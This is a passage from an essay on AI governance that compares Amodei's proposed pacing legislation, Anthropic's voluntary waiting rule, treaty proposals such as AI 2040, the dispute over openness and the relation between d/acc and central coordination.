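Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from the end of November, proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general limit on the pace of progress. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a developer produces a new generation every 180 days, adding 90 days would slow its progress by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because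 staff could keep working with the older model during the wait. Representative Greg Casar thought the proposal inadequate, and he and Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting rule. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the rule. Embedded evaluators should be able to check both the date and the exemptions, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not yet given them full employee-level access, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company that restrains itself voluntarily, just as users of a secret cipher have to trust its supplier.

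Two more ambitious plans would rely on treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose prohibiting dangerous AI research and verifying that it has stopped. They think this would work technically if governments began today, but admit that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will doesn't exist. The 2025 version also concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets.

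The other plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues follow *AI 2027* with a scenario they would like to happen. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The decade would be used to make AI trustworthy and spread power over it widely, though only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

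This plan revives the dispute about openness because it would require developers to publish their research ideas in full, so that outsiders could spot dangerous ones. A commenter on the announcement objected that somebody might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that publishing it would be fatal. He wanted to restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would then stop either government from using the method secretly. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Openness lets people check that a treaty is working, but a single published discovery might make the treaty impossible to enforce.

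### Which one needs the other

If superintelligence is decades away, d/acc can do without most central coordination. Engineers can replace old software and ventilation gradually, and a treaty would be an extra safeguard. If it is only a few years away, d/acc depends on coordination because the slowest defences won't be ready. Buterin seems to accept this at least in part, since he has asked for time to prepare for the strongest cyberattacks.

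Coordination also needs d/acc, because a slowdown with no plan for the time it gains only postpones the danger. *AI 2040* assumes that its treaty will probably collapse eventually, but the filters and verified software that people installed in the meantime would still be there. Some d/acc tools would also make a treaty easier to accept. If cryptography let inspectors confirm what a data centre was doing without seeing its owner's secrets, governments would have less reason to refuse inspections.

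Distributed defence and central authority still conflict over power. Mowshowitz grants in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that any method of pacing gives some group a way to steer part of the world's future, and that people have reason to worry about that. The risk seems smallest when the group can do only one thing, such as stop all large chips, and must do it publicly, for a fixed time, and to everyone, including itself. The risk is much greater when officials decide case by case who may continue, as they would under most licensing schemes. Amodei's evaluators are somewhere in between, since they could report a company but not take over its AI.

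How much central power people need also depends on how soon they speed up their work on defences. Suppose the most important defences would take ten years at the present pace, superintelligence is three years away, and a pause using the chip switch can add two more. If everyone keeps to the present pace until the pause begins, they will have seven years' work left and two years to do it, so they will have to work three and a half times as fast. If they double their pace today, they will finish just as the pause ends.
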